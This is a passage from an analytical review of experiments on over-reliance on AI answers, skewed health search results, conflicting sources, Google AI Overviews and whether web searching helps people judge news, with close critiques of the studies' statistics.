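Goyal and colleagues found that people without the background accepted most of the wrong answers, although they could not check them from the text. The background reduced over-reliance by 14 percentage points, which was only just significant, and did not make people reject more right answers. The gain in total accuracy was not significant, partly because only three answers in ten were wrong.

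People with the background still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, although the two paragraphs together contained everything they needed. Highlighting the key sentences made no difference (people accepted 46% of wrong answers), so they could probably find those sentences without help. They may have failed to combine the two facts, or trusted the system enough not to try.

Confidence rose for both correct judgements (p = 0.08) and wrong ones (p = 0.03). The paper's introduction calls both increases significant, but neither p-value is below the paper's own threshold of 0.01. The 0.08 may be a misprint, because the increase is about six times its standard error, which should give a p-value close to zero. The evidence is weaker for the increase for wrong judgements, which is the more worrying of the two.

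Some people noticed that a fact was missing but accepted the answer anyway. One participant, asked what type of game two titles were, wrote that "the article only has one game info in there". They still reported being certain because they thought the AI was right most of the time.

### Background on the wrong subject

Goyal and colleagues gave another group useful background for about half of the questions, and background that was on topic but didn't settle the question for the rest. With useful background, this group accepted 93% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. With the other kind, they accepted 74% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Only the difference for right answers was significant.

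Useless background therefore mainly caused under-reliance. Accuracy on those questions was 65%, below both the 70% that people would have scored by accepting every answer and the 73% scored by the group with no background. Accuracy also fell in the Wikipedia experiment when the search missed a necessary sentence.

One possible reason is that people who saw a single relevant paragraph assumed it was enough. People in the mixed group had seen useful background on other questions, so they may have known what kind of fact to expect and noticed that the useless paragraph lacked it. Even if they did, it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more right answers than the group without background and about as many wrong ones.

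### Search results tilted eight to two

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, tested one-sided evidence on 60 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student rated ten medical treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag or cinnamon for diabetes, as "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive". Five of the treatments help and five don't, according to Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of the available clinical trials, so "inconclusive" was never correct.

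In eight treatments, students saw a page of ten search results that linked to copies of real web pages. They could open as many as they liked but couldn't run another search. Either eight results were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse. The researchers put the first correct result either first or third, because eye-tracking studies show that people pay about half as much attention to the third result as to the first. In the other two treatments, students answered without search results.

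| Search results | First correct result | Correct | Opposite of the truth | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten wrong | Third | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| Eight of ten wrong | First | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Eight of ten correct | Third | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Eight of ten correct | First | 70% | 6% | 24% |

Whether the retrieved results were mostly correct or mostly wrong had a highly significant effect on accuracy, which rose from 43% to an average of 65% with mostly correct results and fell to 23% with mostly wrong ones. The position of the first correct result did not have a significant effect (p = 0.16), and when most results were wrong, moving a correct one to the top made no difference.

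Students who saw mostly wrong search results gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, but were hardly more doubtful. The share of answers that were the opposite of the truth nearly doubled, from 20% without search results to 38% with mostly wrong ones, while the share that were "inconclusive" rose only from 37% to 39%.

The damage was greatest for treatments that don't work. These figures are averages of the results that Pogacar and colleagues report for each treatment.

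| | No search | Eight of ten wrong | Eight of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that help | 48% | 37% | 73% |
| Treatments that don't help | 38% | 10% | 56% |

When eight pages claimed that a useless treatment works, only one answer in ten was correct, and no answers were correct on the question about cinnamon and diabetes. Pogacar and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a preference for positive answers. They cite an earlier experiment by Ryen White in which the search results favoured the correct answer to a medical question. Accuracy was 74.9% when that answer was "yes" and 63.1% when it was "no".

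The pages themselves may also have contributed. For some treatments, the researchers couldn't find eight pages stating that the treatment doesn't work, so they used pages about its side effects instead. Side effects are less direct evidence that a treatment doesn't work, which would make a tilt towards "does not help" less persuasive than a tilt towards "helps", whichever was true.

### Why opening more pages did not reveal the tilt

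Students shown mostly wrong results could still have found the correct answer, since two of the ten pages were correct and one of these was always among the first three. The difficulty was knowing which pages to believe. Students opened about four pages per question. Someone who opens four of the ten at random has a one-in-three chance of seeing no correct page and a 13% chance of seeing both. Even someone who saw both would also see two wrong pages, so no choice of four pages would give a majority for the correct answer.

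Knowing about the treatment gave students some protection against wrong search results. When most results were wrong, students who said they knew the treatment well answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Their accuracy was still below the 43% for students without search results, although that difference could be due to chance.

Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, reanalysed the clicks from the same experiment. When most results were wrong, accuracy was 41% if the last page a student opened was correct and 18% if it was wrong. The first page mattered less, with accuracy of 29% if it was correct and 21% if it was wrong. Abualsaud and Smucker suggest that people give more weight to what they read last. But students chose when to stop, so a student who already believed that cinnamon helps may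 have kept reading until they found a page that agreed. The experiment didn't record what students believed beforehand.

Abualsaud and Smucker also compared people who opened exactly two pages, one correct and one wrong. Accuracy was 56% when they opened the correct page last and 28% when they opened it first. The titles and extracts of the other eight results could explain much of this difference, because the figures appear to combine mostly correct and mostly wrong lists of results. Students who read down the list would tend to open the correct page last when two wrong results headed a mostly correct list, and first when a correct result headed a mostly wrong list.

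### How often real results tilt this far

Pogacar and colleagues chose the eight-to-two ratio because an earlier audit by White and Hassan found that, on average, about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for a medical treatment said it helps. If results lean that way whether or not a treatment works, a search for a useless treatment would resemble the experiment's worst condition. Pages where eight of ten results wrongly dismiss an effective treatment would be less common.

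A newer estimate is much lower. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that 10% to 15% of top-ranked pages gave wrong answers to yes-or-no health questions. At that rate, a search would return one or two wrong results in ten on average, like the better condition in the experiment. But the errors could be concentrated in a few questions with mostly wrong results. The same evaluation found that search engines failed more often on the questions that language models also answered badly. A person checking a chatbot with a search engine would then get the worst pages for the questions the chatbot was most likely to get wrong.

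### When an AI answer hides the tilt

A chatbot that answers from retrieved pages may combine eight wrong pages and two correct ones into a single answer. In *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023), researchers gave ChatGPT a health question and one web page about the treatment. An incorrect page could make it give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, but any system that relies on retrieved pages needs a way to discount bad ones.

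People who see a results page can tell that two of the ten results disagree with the others. If a chatbot mentions only the majority view, its readers don't see that disagreement, and the quality of the writing may not alert them to a problem. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, an MIT Media Lab study, 300 people rated answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Doctors had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. On average, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The study didn't vary the balance of the sources behind the answers, so it can't show whether one-sided sources mislead chatbot users as much as they misled the students.

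### Sources that contradict each other

A reader with two conflicting pages at least knows that one of them may be wrong. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied claims with conflicting evidence in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. One example was the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba left the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A Google search returned a Mehr News Agency report supporting the claim and a BBC page contradicting it.

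Researchers searched for 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged true or false, and kept the first ten pages for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims. Human annotators agreed that the pages conflicted for only 287 of these, so it isn't always easy to tell whether sources contradict each other.

Most of the paper is about language models, but it includes a small test with people. Four researchers in language technology each judged ten claims from a set of 20. They saw either no information about the publishers, accurate descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check (a website that rates news outlets), or a mixture of these and machine-generated descriptions.

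| Information about the publishers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.45% |
| Accurate descriptions | 50.34% |
| Accurate and machine-generated descriptions | 48.47% |

Ge and colleagues conclude that accurate descriptions improved people's judgements and that machine-generated ones misled them. The differences in accuracy are too small to support either conclusion. The best and worst results are less than two points apart. If each of the four participants judged ten claims under each condition, there were 40 judgements per condition, and one different answer would change accuracy by 2.5 points.

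It is also unclear what the percentages measure. If each of the 40 judgements was scored right or wrong, accuracy would be a multiple of 2.5%, but none of the three figures is. The evaluators often answered "unsure", but Ge and colleagues don't report how often, or how they scored those answers. If they counted "unsure" as wrong, accuracy near 50% could reflect sensible caution. If they left those answers out, the evaluators' definite answers were right only about half the time. The evaluators also worked with language technology professionally, so their results may not apply to ordinary readers.

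The finding that people tend to trust familiar kinds of publisher is better supported. The annotators who checked for conflicts also rated each source's credibility, and they rated only about 4% of mainstream news sources unreliable, whereas the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated about 30% unreliable. Part of this gap comes from the annotators' scale, which included a "neutral" rating that they gave to more than a third of these sources. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that the website's ratings may be biased. Still, someone who settles a conflict by choosing the better-known news outlet would sometimes choose badly.

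To write each machine-generated description, a language model looked up the publisher's Wikipedia summary and ten of its headlines, then ran 42 Google searches to fill in the publisher's history and any failed fact-checks. This method can go wrong when little has been written about a publisher. For example, when the question was whether Britain's deficit had fallen under the Conservatives, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had data showing that it had, but the website Tax Research UK disagreed. The description rated Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and a language model that relied on it gave the wrong answer. A person could make the same mistake, particularly if they had never heard of either source.

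### When Google's two answers disagree

Google sometimes answers a search with both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, an extract from a single web page. In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, and both answers appeared for 322 of them (*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, 2025).

Hu and colleagues counted two answers as consistent if there was "no clear countervailing and contradictory statement/evidence" between them. One answer could add details or use different words. They sorted contradictions into three types:

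- direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe"
- different numbers, such as ages or durations that don't overlap
- other mismatches, such as different conditions, levels of risk or interpretations of the question

| Type of contradiction | Full answers | Highlighted text only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches | 11.8% | 14.9% |
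| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

The two answers disagreed on about a third of the 322 pages that showed both, but they directly contradicted each other on only about six. These contradictions were all on pages for yes-or-no questions, and affected 11.1% of those pages. Disagreement also varied by question type, and more than half of the answers to "when" questions gave different numbers. The researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of most question types, so the overall rate could be higher or lower in people's everyday searches.

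Some of the printed examples barely conflict. On the best sleeping position in pregnancy, both answers recommended the left side, but only one mentioned a higher risk of stillbirth in other positions. For "how to bring up a newborn baby", the AI Overview covered raising a child and the snippet explained how to lift a baby. These differences matter to a reader, but the two answers in each pair could both be true.

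In other cases, an unstated condition explains the conflict. The AI Overview listed feta as potentially unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Hu and colleagues explain that feta made from unpasteurised milk may contain *Listeria*, bacteria that can cause miscarriage. A reader who only compared the two websites' reputations wouldn't learn that they need to check whether the milk was pasteurised. Highlighting can make such problems worse by separating a statement from its conditions, which may be one reason the highlighted text conflicted more often than the full answers did.

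The audit had no participants, so it can't show how many people notice these conflicts or how they respond. Someone who reads only the answer at the top of the page won't see a contradiction.

### Why each defect needs a different remedy

Readers can notice a gap in the evidence only if they know what the answer requires. For the question about the film, they have to confirm that the actress was in it and that she isn't Swedish. An interface could list both requirements and show that the evidence covers only one. DeepMind's fact-checker already splits statements into separate claims like this. Goyal and colleagues didn't test such a list, but their results suggest it would solve only part of the problem, because people accepted 47% of wrong answers even when the evidence was complete.

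A list of requirements wouldn't have helped the students who judged medical treatments, because every results page had plenty of text about whether the treatment worked. They could see that most pages agreed, but not whether most of the medical evidence did. Reading more results from the same search might only have added more pages with the same error. A reader needs a source outside the results, such as a Cochrane review, to tell that the results are skewed. Pogacar and colleagues want search engines to do more to select accurate pages. They point out that the usual measures of search quality score a wrong page the same as a useless one, although a wrong page can cancel out the benefit of a good one.

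A reader could also search again with the opposite wording, such as asking whether a food is unsafe instead of safe. This might reveal bias caused by the wording, but Hu and colleagues found no significant link between a question's wording and whether the AI Overview's answer was positive or negative (p = 0.08). If most of the available pages share an error, both versions of the question will probably lead to it.

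When sources conflict, the reader already has a reason to look further, and information about the publishers or the conditions under which each statement is true then helps. Removing the less credible sources may not work. When Ge and colleagues did this for three language models, using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, accuracy changed by less than half a point on the larger of their two sets of claims. Ranking credible sources higher lowered accuracy by two to four points, perhaps because the most credible page doesn't always contain the relevant facts. Adding descriptions of the publishers beside the text raised it by one to two points. These results are for models, and their test with four people was too small to show whether readers would benefit in the same way.

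Removing conflicting evidence can also leave readers with only one side. Google had generated another 157 AI Overviews that it hid from users. When a featured snippet was present, only 31% of the hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google had good reason to hide many of them, since they were more often irrelevant and some contained anti-vaccination material. But hiding one side of a conflict makes the page look consistent, which helps the reader only if the remaining answer is right.

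Showing equal numbers of pages for and against every treatment would make settled questions look open. Even when the search results favoured one side, students who judged useless treatments chose "inconclusive" more often (97 of 240 answers) than the correct "does not help" (79). An even split would give them another reason to choose "inconclusive".

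## Searching the web to judge news articles

The students who judged medical treatments got a fixed page of results and couldn't run their own searches. People who choose their own search words partly decide which pages they get. Two research teams tested whether this kind of searching helps people judge news articles, with seemingly contradictory results. One found that searching brought non-experts' judgements closer to those of journalists, while the other found that it made people more likely to believe false articles. The claims came from news websites, not AI systems, so the results are evidence about how well non-experts check claims in general.

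### Closer agreement with journalists

For *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly gave each worker one of three versions of a task. In the first, workers skimmed an article for about a minute and rated it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). In the second, they also searched the web for up to five minutes, looking for evidence on both sides, and submitted the most convincing link they found. In the third, they reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted, instead of searching themselves. The researchers chose the most popular link among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall, so that no political side would supply all the evidence.

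The team started with 374 articles and dropped six that had gone offline. For each article and each version of the task, they collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives. Four experienced journalists rated the same articles after doing their own searches. The table shows agreement as a correlation, where 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

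| | No research | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between liberals and conservatives | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

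To match three journalists, a group's average rating had to predict a fourth journalist's ratings as well as the average of the other three did. About 15 workers who searched could do this, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 8 to 53. The standard was not very high, because agreement between two journalists averaged only 0.65. A single worker who searched was well below that, at 0.52.

Searching also narrowed the partisan gap, but not on every kind of article. On 109 articles that Facebook had classed as political, agreement between liberals and conservatives rose from 0.69 without research to 0.81 with it, but agreement between an individual worker and an individual journalist hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.43.

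Across all the articles, about seven liberals who searched matched three journalists, but even 18 conservatives who searched did not match two journalists. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the liberals judged the articles better or the journalists shared some of the liberals' political leanings.

The workers earned 50 cents per article without research and $1 with it. By the figures in the table, matching one journalist would cost $4 either way, for eight workers without research or four who searched. Searching is worth paying for only if a higher standard is needed. About $16 would pay for enough searchers to match three journalists, which no group without research did at any size up to 54.

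### Why separate searches beat shared links

Individual workers judged articles equally well whether they searched for evidence themselves or read links other people had found. Groups of five or more did better when their members searched. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links make the same mistakes, which averaging their judgements can't remove.

A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If r is the agreement between one worker and a journalist, and c is the agreement between two workers, then

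agreement between the average of k workers and a journalist = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

For 18 workers who searched, r is 0.521 and c is 0.458, so the formula gives about 0.75. Resnick and colleagues measured 0.74. As the group grows, the result rises toward a limit of r / √c. This limit is about 0.77 for workers who searched, 0.73 for workers who read shared links, and 0.71 for workers who did no research. It is lower for shared links than for searching because workers who read the same links agreed more with each other (c = 0.510). The average of three journalists scored 0.73, so only a group of workers who searched could clearly exceed it.

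### More belief in false articles

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on popular news articles. Most of the experiments used the day's most popular article from each of five groups of websites: liberal and conservative mainstream news, and low-quality sites with a liberal, a conservative or no clear leaning. Professional fact-checkers judged each article, and their most common verdict was treated as the correct answer. Participants rated the article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

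The table gives the change in the share of people who rated an article true when the researchers asked them to search.

| Experiment | When people judged the articles | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
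| 3 | Three to five months later | Same people before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 (COVID-19 only) | Within 72 hours | Same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Within 72 hours | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

All five increases for false articles were statistically significant. In the first experiment, the share of people who believed a false article rose from about 30% to about 36%. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly labelled an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article switched the other way.

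Experiments 2, 3 and 4 had no group that reconsidered an article without searching, so part of the change could come from answering the same question twice. In Experiment 5, 62% of the people asked to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, probably because the searchers' browser extension was harder to use. The people who remained in each group were similar in age, education and other background traits, but could still have differed in patience or care. Drop-out was more even in Experiment 1 (58% and 51% after the consent questions), so its 5.7-point rise is the safest estimate. However, that estimate is based on only 13 false articles, and the matching rise on a seven-point scale was not significant.

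The effect also depended on how clearly false an article was. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and searching raised belief less for the articles they most agreed were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the direction of the results did not change, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Some of the remaining articles may have misled readers by leaving out context rather than by getting facts wrong. Readers who searched could confirm the facts and overlook what was missing.

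### What Google showed people who searched

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results for each search. Aslett and colleagues called a site unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade the standards of news websites. When people searched about a false article, 38% of them got at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% when the article was true.

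People who searched were more likely than those who didn't to believe false articles if at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites. If every result came from a site that scored above 85, they were no more likely to believe them. When all the searchers were split into quarters by the average quality of their results, the lower two quarters were more likely to believe false articles than the group that didn't search, and the upper two showed no significant difference.

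These comparisons can't prove that the bad results caused the belief, because the researchers didn't decide who got which results. Someone already inclined to believe an article might choose search terms that bring up sites with the same view. The University of Waterloo experiment gives better evidence that bad results can mislead people, because the researchers there set the share of wrong results. The browser records show that people can get such results from their own searches.

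On average, even people whose searches returned only high-quality sites believed false articles about as often as people who hadn't searched.

### How copying a headline brings back the same story

One article in the fifth experiment had a headline that began "U.S. faces engineered famine". If a reader pastes this into a search engine, the results favour pages with those words. A newspaper that covers harvests or food prices is unlikely to use "engineered famine", because the phrase implies that somebody planned the famine. The most likely matches are the article itself, copies on other websites and pages that share its view. The reader can mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, though the pages may all go back to one source.

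Researchers call a topic or phrase a data void when a search engine has little credible material to show for it. Low-quality publishers can make the problem worse by repeating distinctive phrases and republishing each other's stories. New stories are especially vulnerable because fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, and most false stories are never fact-checked.

Aslett and colleagues looked at the searches people made about the famine article. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% brought up an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it.

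Across all the false articles, about 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap arose because searches returned the original article itself. Excluding that article from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or address.

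Copying an article's headline or address into a search often returns unreliable sites, but it can't be the main cause of such results. Out of 1,000 searches, 90 would be copied headlines or addresses, and about 69 of those would return an unreliable site. Of the other 910, about 191 would. Nearly three-quarters of the searches with unreliable results therefore used other wording, which could still include a loaded phrase from the article.

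Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, reanalysed these searches to see whether partial copying mattered too. They examined 765 searches about false or misleading articles after which people reached a definite verdict. People who ended up believing the article used more of the headline's words and kept doing so in later searches. People who recognised it as false started with fewer of those words and used even fewer as they went on. They also made slightly more searches (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and got results from sites with a higher average NewsGuard score (87.3 against 82.9).

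Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search. The pattern is consistent with that, but readers' existing beliefs could also influence their search terms. A reader who already doubts the famine story might type "food shortage forecast", while one who believes it might type "engineered famine". The records also contain no clicks, so we don't know which pages readers opened.

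Their measure of copying may also understate the effect of a single borrowed phrase. It divides the number of words that the search and headline share by the number of different words in both together. The famine headline has 18 different words, so pasting in the whole headline scores 1, but typing only "engineered famine" scores 2/18, or 0.11. That counts as little copying, although those two words brought up unreliable sites.

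To test search wording without relying on people's own choices, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, write searches for the 17 false articles from the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text. The model then revised its searches after seeing the results. The quality of the results varied with the part of the article it had used, and when a first search was poor, the next was better if the model drew on the full page of results. The team then changed a search page to try to teach people better search habits, with limited success. Participants who read the search listings in full seemed to write better searches, perhaps because the listings gave them words that weren't in the article.

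### What the full text and the source add

In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, much of the same team (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) also tested how well people judge news within 48 hours of publication. They registered their predictions in advance and randomly gave people either the headline and opening or the full article, with or without its source.

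People who could read the full text matched the fact-checkers more often, by 8.9 percentage points when the source was hidden and 5.9 when it was visible. Experiments that show only headlines may therefore underestimate how well people judge whole articles.

When people could see the full article, knowing its source lowered the share who rated articles from low-quality sites as true by 7 percentage points and raised the share for mainstream sites by 4.3 points. When they saw only the headline, knowing the source had a similar effect for low-quality sites but did not significantly raise the share for mainstream sites. People who opened the full article with its source did so on the actual website, so they could also judge the site's design and advertisements.

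Aslett and colleagues describe this as better discernment, but these comparisons measured belief in articles grouped by type of source, not by accuracy. Low-quality sites also publish true articles, and a reader who distrusts everything on such a site will reject those too. The source helps readers when its quality matches the article's accuracy, as in the common case of a false story on a disreputable website.

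In a second experiment, asking people to search the web as well raised the share who rated true articles as true by 7.1 points and the share who rated false articles as true by 5.9. Belief in false articles rose by 9 points among people whose politics matched the article and by 12 among people whose politics didn't, so political sympathy did not explain the result. The design and main figures are nearly identical to those of the first experiment in the team's other paper (7.2 and 5.7 points). The two papers may be based on largely the same responses, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

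Searching did not change how often people correctly labelled false articles as false or misleading, although the paper's introduction says they did so less often after searching. If the share who chose "true" rose and the share who chose "false or misleading" stayed about the same, the additional "true" answers must have come, on balance, from people who would otherwise have answered "could not determine". Searching therefore mostly replaced uncertainty with a wrong answer, much as access to a chatbot made people less willing to say "I don't know" about film details.

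### Explaining the disagreement

The choice of articles doesn't explain the different results. Resnick and colleagues took 165 of their articles from a collection that members of the other team had built using the same daily selection from five groups of websites. The dates also overlap with those of the first two experiments on belief in false articles, so the two teams probably used many of the same stories. Among the 98 articles in this collection from non-mainstream sites, searching still raised agreement between one worker and a journalist from 0.28 to 0.33. About four workers who searched could match one journalist, compared with 16 or 17 who didn't.

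Timing looks like a better explanation, though one experiment counts against it. Resnick's workers rated articles weeks to months after publication, when fact-checks and follow-up reports had had time to appear, while most of the other participants searched within two or three days. But the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues repeated the second after three to five months and found almost the same rise in belief. Better information may appear over time, but most readers may still not find it.

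Both teams also required people to submit the best link they found, so that requirement can't explain why searching helped in one case and harmed in the other. The instructions did differ in emphasis. Resnick's workers had to look for both supporting and challenging evidence. Aslett's participants could submit evidence for or against the claim, and if they found nothing from a source they trusted, they were told to find the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That could have led some people to rely on a page they would normally have ignored. But Aslett and colleagues found similar effects with other wordings in an additional experiment, which makes this explanation less likely.

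In Resnick's experiment, individual workers agreed more with journalists when they searched the web, but the gain was modest. Averaging the workers' judgements made the gain larger, though a group average can look accurate even when many people in the group are wrong about a particular article.

The difference in how the studies measured success explains more. Correlation depends on whether people rank articles in the right order and how far apart they rate them, not on how much they believe overall. In an invented example, people who don't search rate true articles 3.5 for misleadingness on average and false ones 5.0, while people who search rate them 2.5 and 4.5. The searchers trust false articles more, which Aslett and colleagues would count as harm. But the searchers' ratings also separate true from false articles by 2 points instead of 1.5, which would tend to raise the correlation with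 journalists' ratings.

In the two experiments that compared separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles more than belief in false ones, by 1.5 points in the first experiment and 4.3 points in the fifth. In the three experiments that asked the same people twice, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones. One reason may be that most people already believed true stories from mainstream sites before they searched, so belief in those stories had less room to rise.

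Still, the measure can't explain everything. When Resnick's workers did research, they agreed more often that an article deserved a 1, but also that one deserved a 7. Searching apparently convinced many of them that certain articles were false, which a general drift towards belief would not do. The most direct comparison would be to check whether Resnick's searchers rated the false articles that both teams used as more or less misleading than the other workers did.

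The participants may also have differed. Resnick's workers had to pass a quiz on the instructions and a short test of political knowledge. Only 28% of those assigned to search qualified, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research, so the searchers may already have been more capable or careful. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 39% of the workers assigned to review links qualified, and a single link reviewer agreed with a journalist as closely as a single searcher did. But the links came from the more heavily screened searchers, who may have found better pages than an ordinary participant would.

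The journalists in Resnick's study also had to search the web before rating the articles. If a search led journalists and workers to the same pages, their ratings would move closer together whether or not the pages were correct. Agreement with journalists is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with an answer established in another way.

Searching can reduce belief in false claims under other conditions. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of a misleading video after watching it and again after searching the web. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had found the videos rather unconvincing from the start, and their searches may have confirmed those doubts. Like the experiments that found the opposite, this one compared the same people before and after searching, so it can't separate the effect of searching from that of answering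 again.

### How often the articles are true

The value of searching also depends on how many of the articles people check are true. Suppose people check 1,000 articles, of which 900 are true. Based on the changes in the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching would lead them to believe about 65 more of the true articles and about six more of the false ones. If 500 were true, they would believe about 36 more true articles and 28 or 29 more false ones. If 200 were true, the increases would be about 14 and 46.

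People read far more true news than false, but they may search only when a story looks suspicious, and advice to search is usually aimed at those stories. In these experiments, the researchers chose the articles and told people when to search. Aslett and colleagues found that people in the comparison group who searched without being asked were also more likely to believe the false articles. Since these people chose when to search, some may have been looking for support for a story they already believed.
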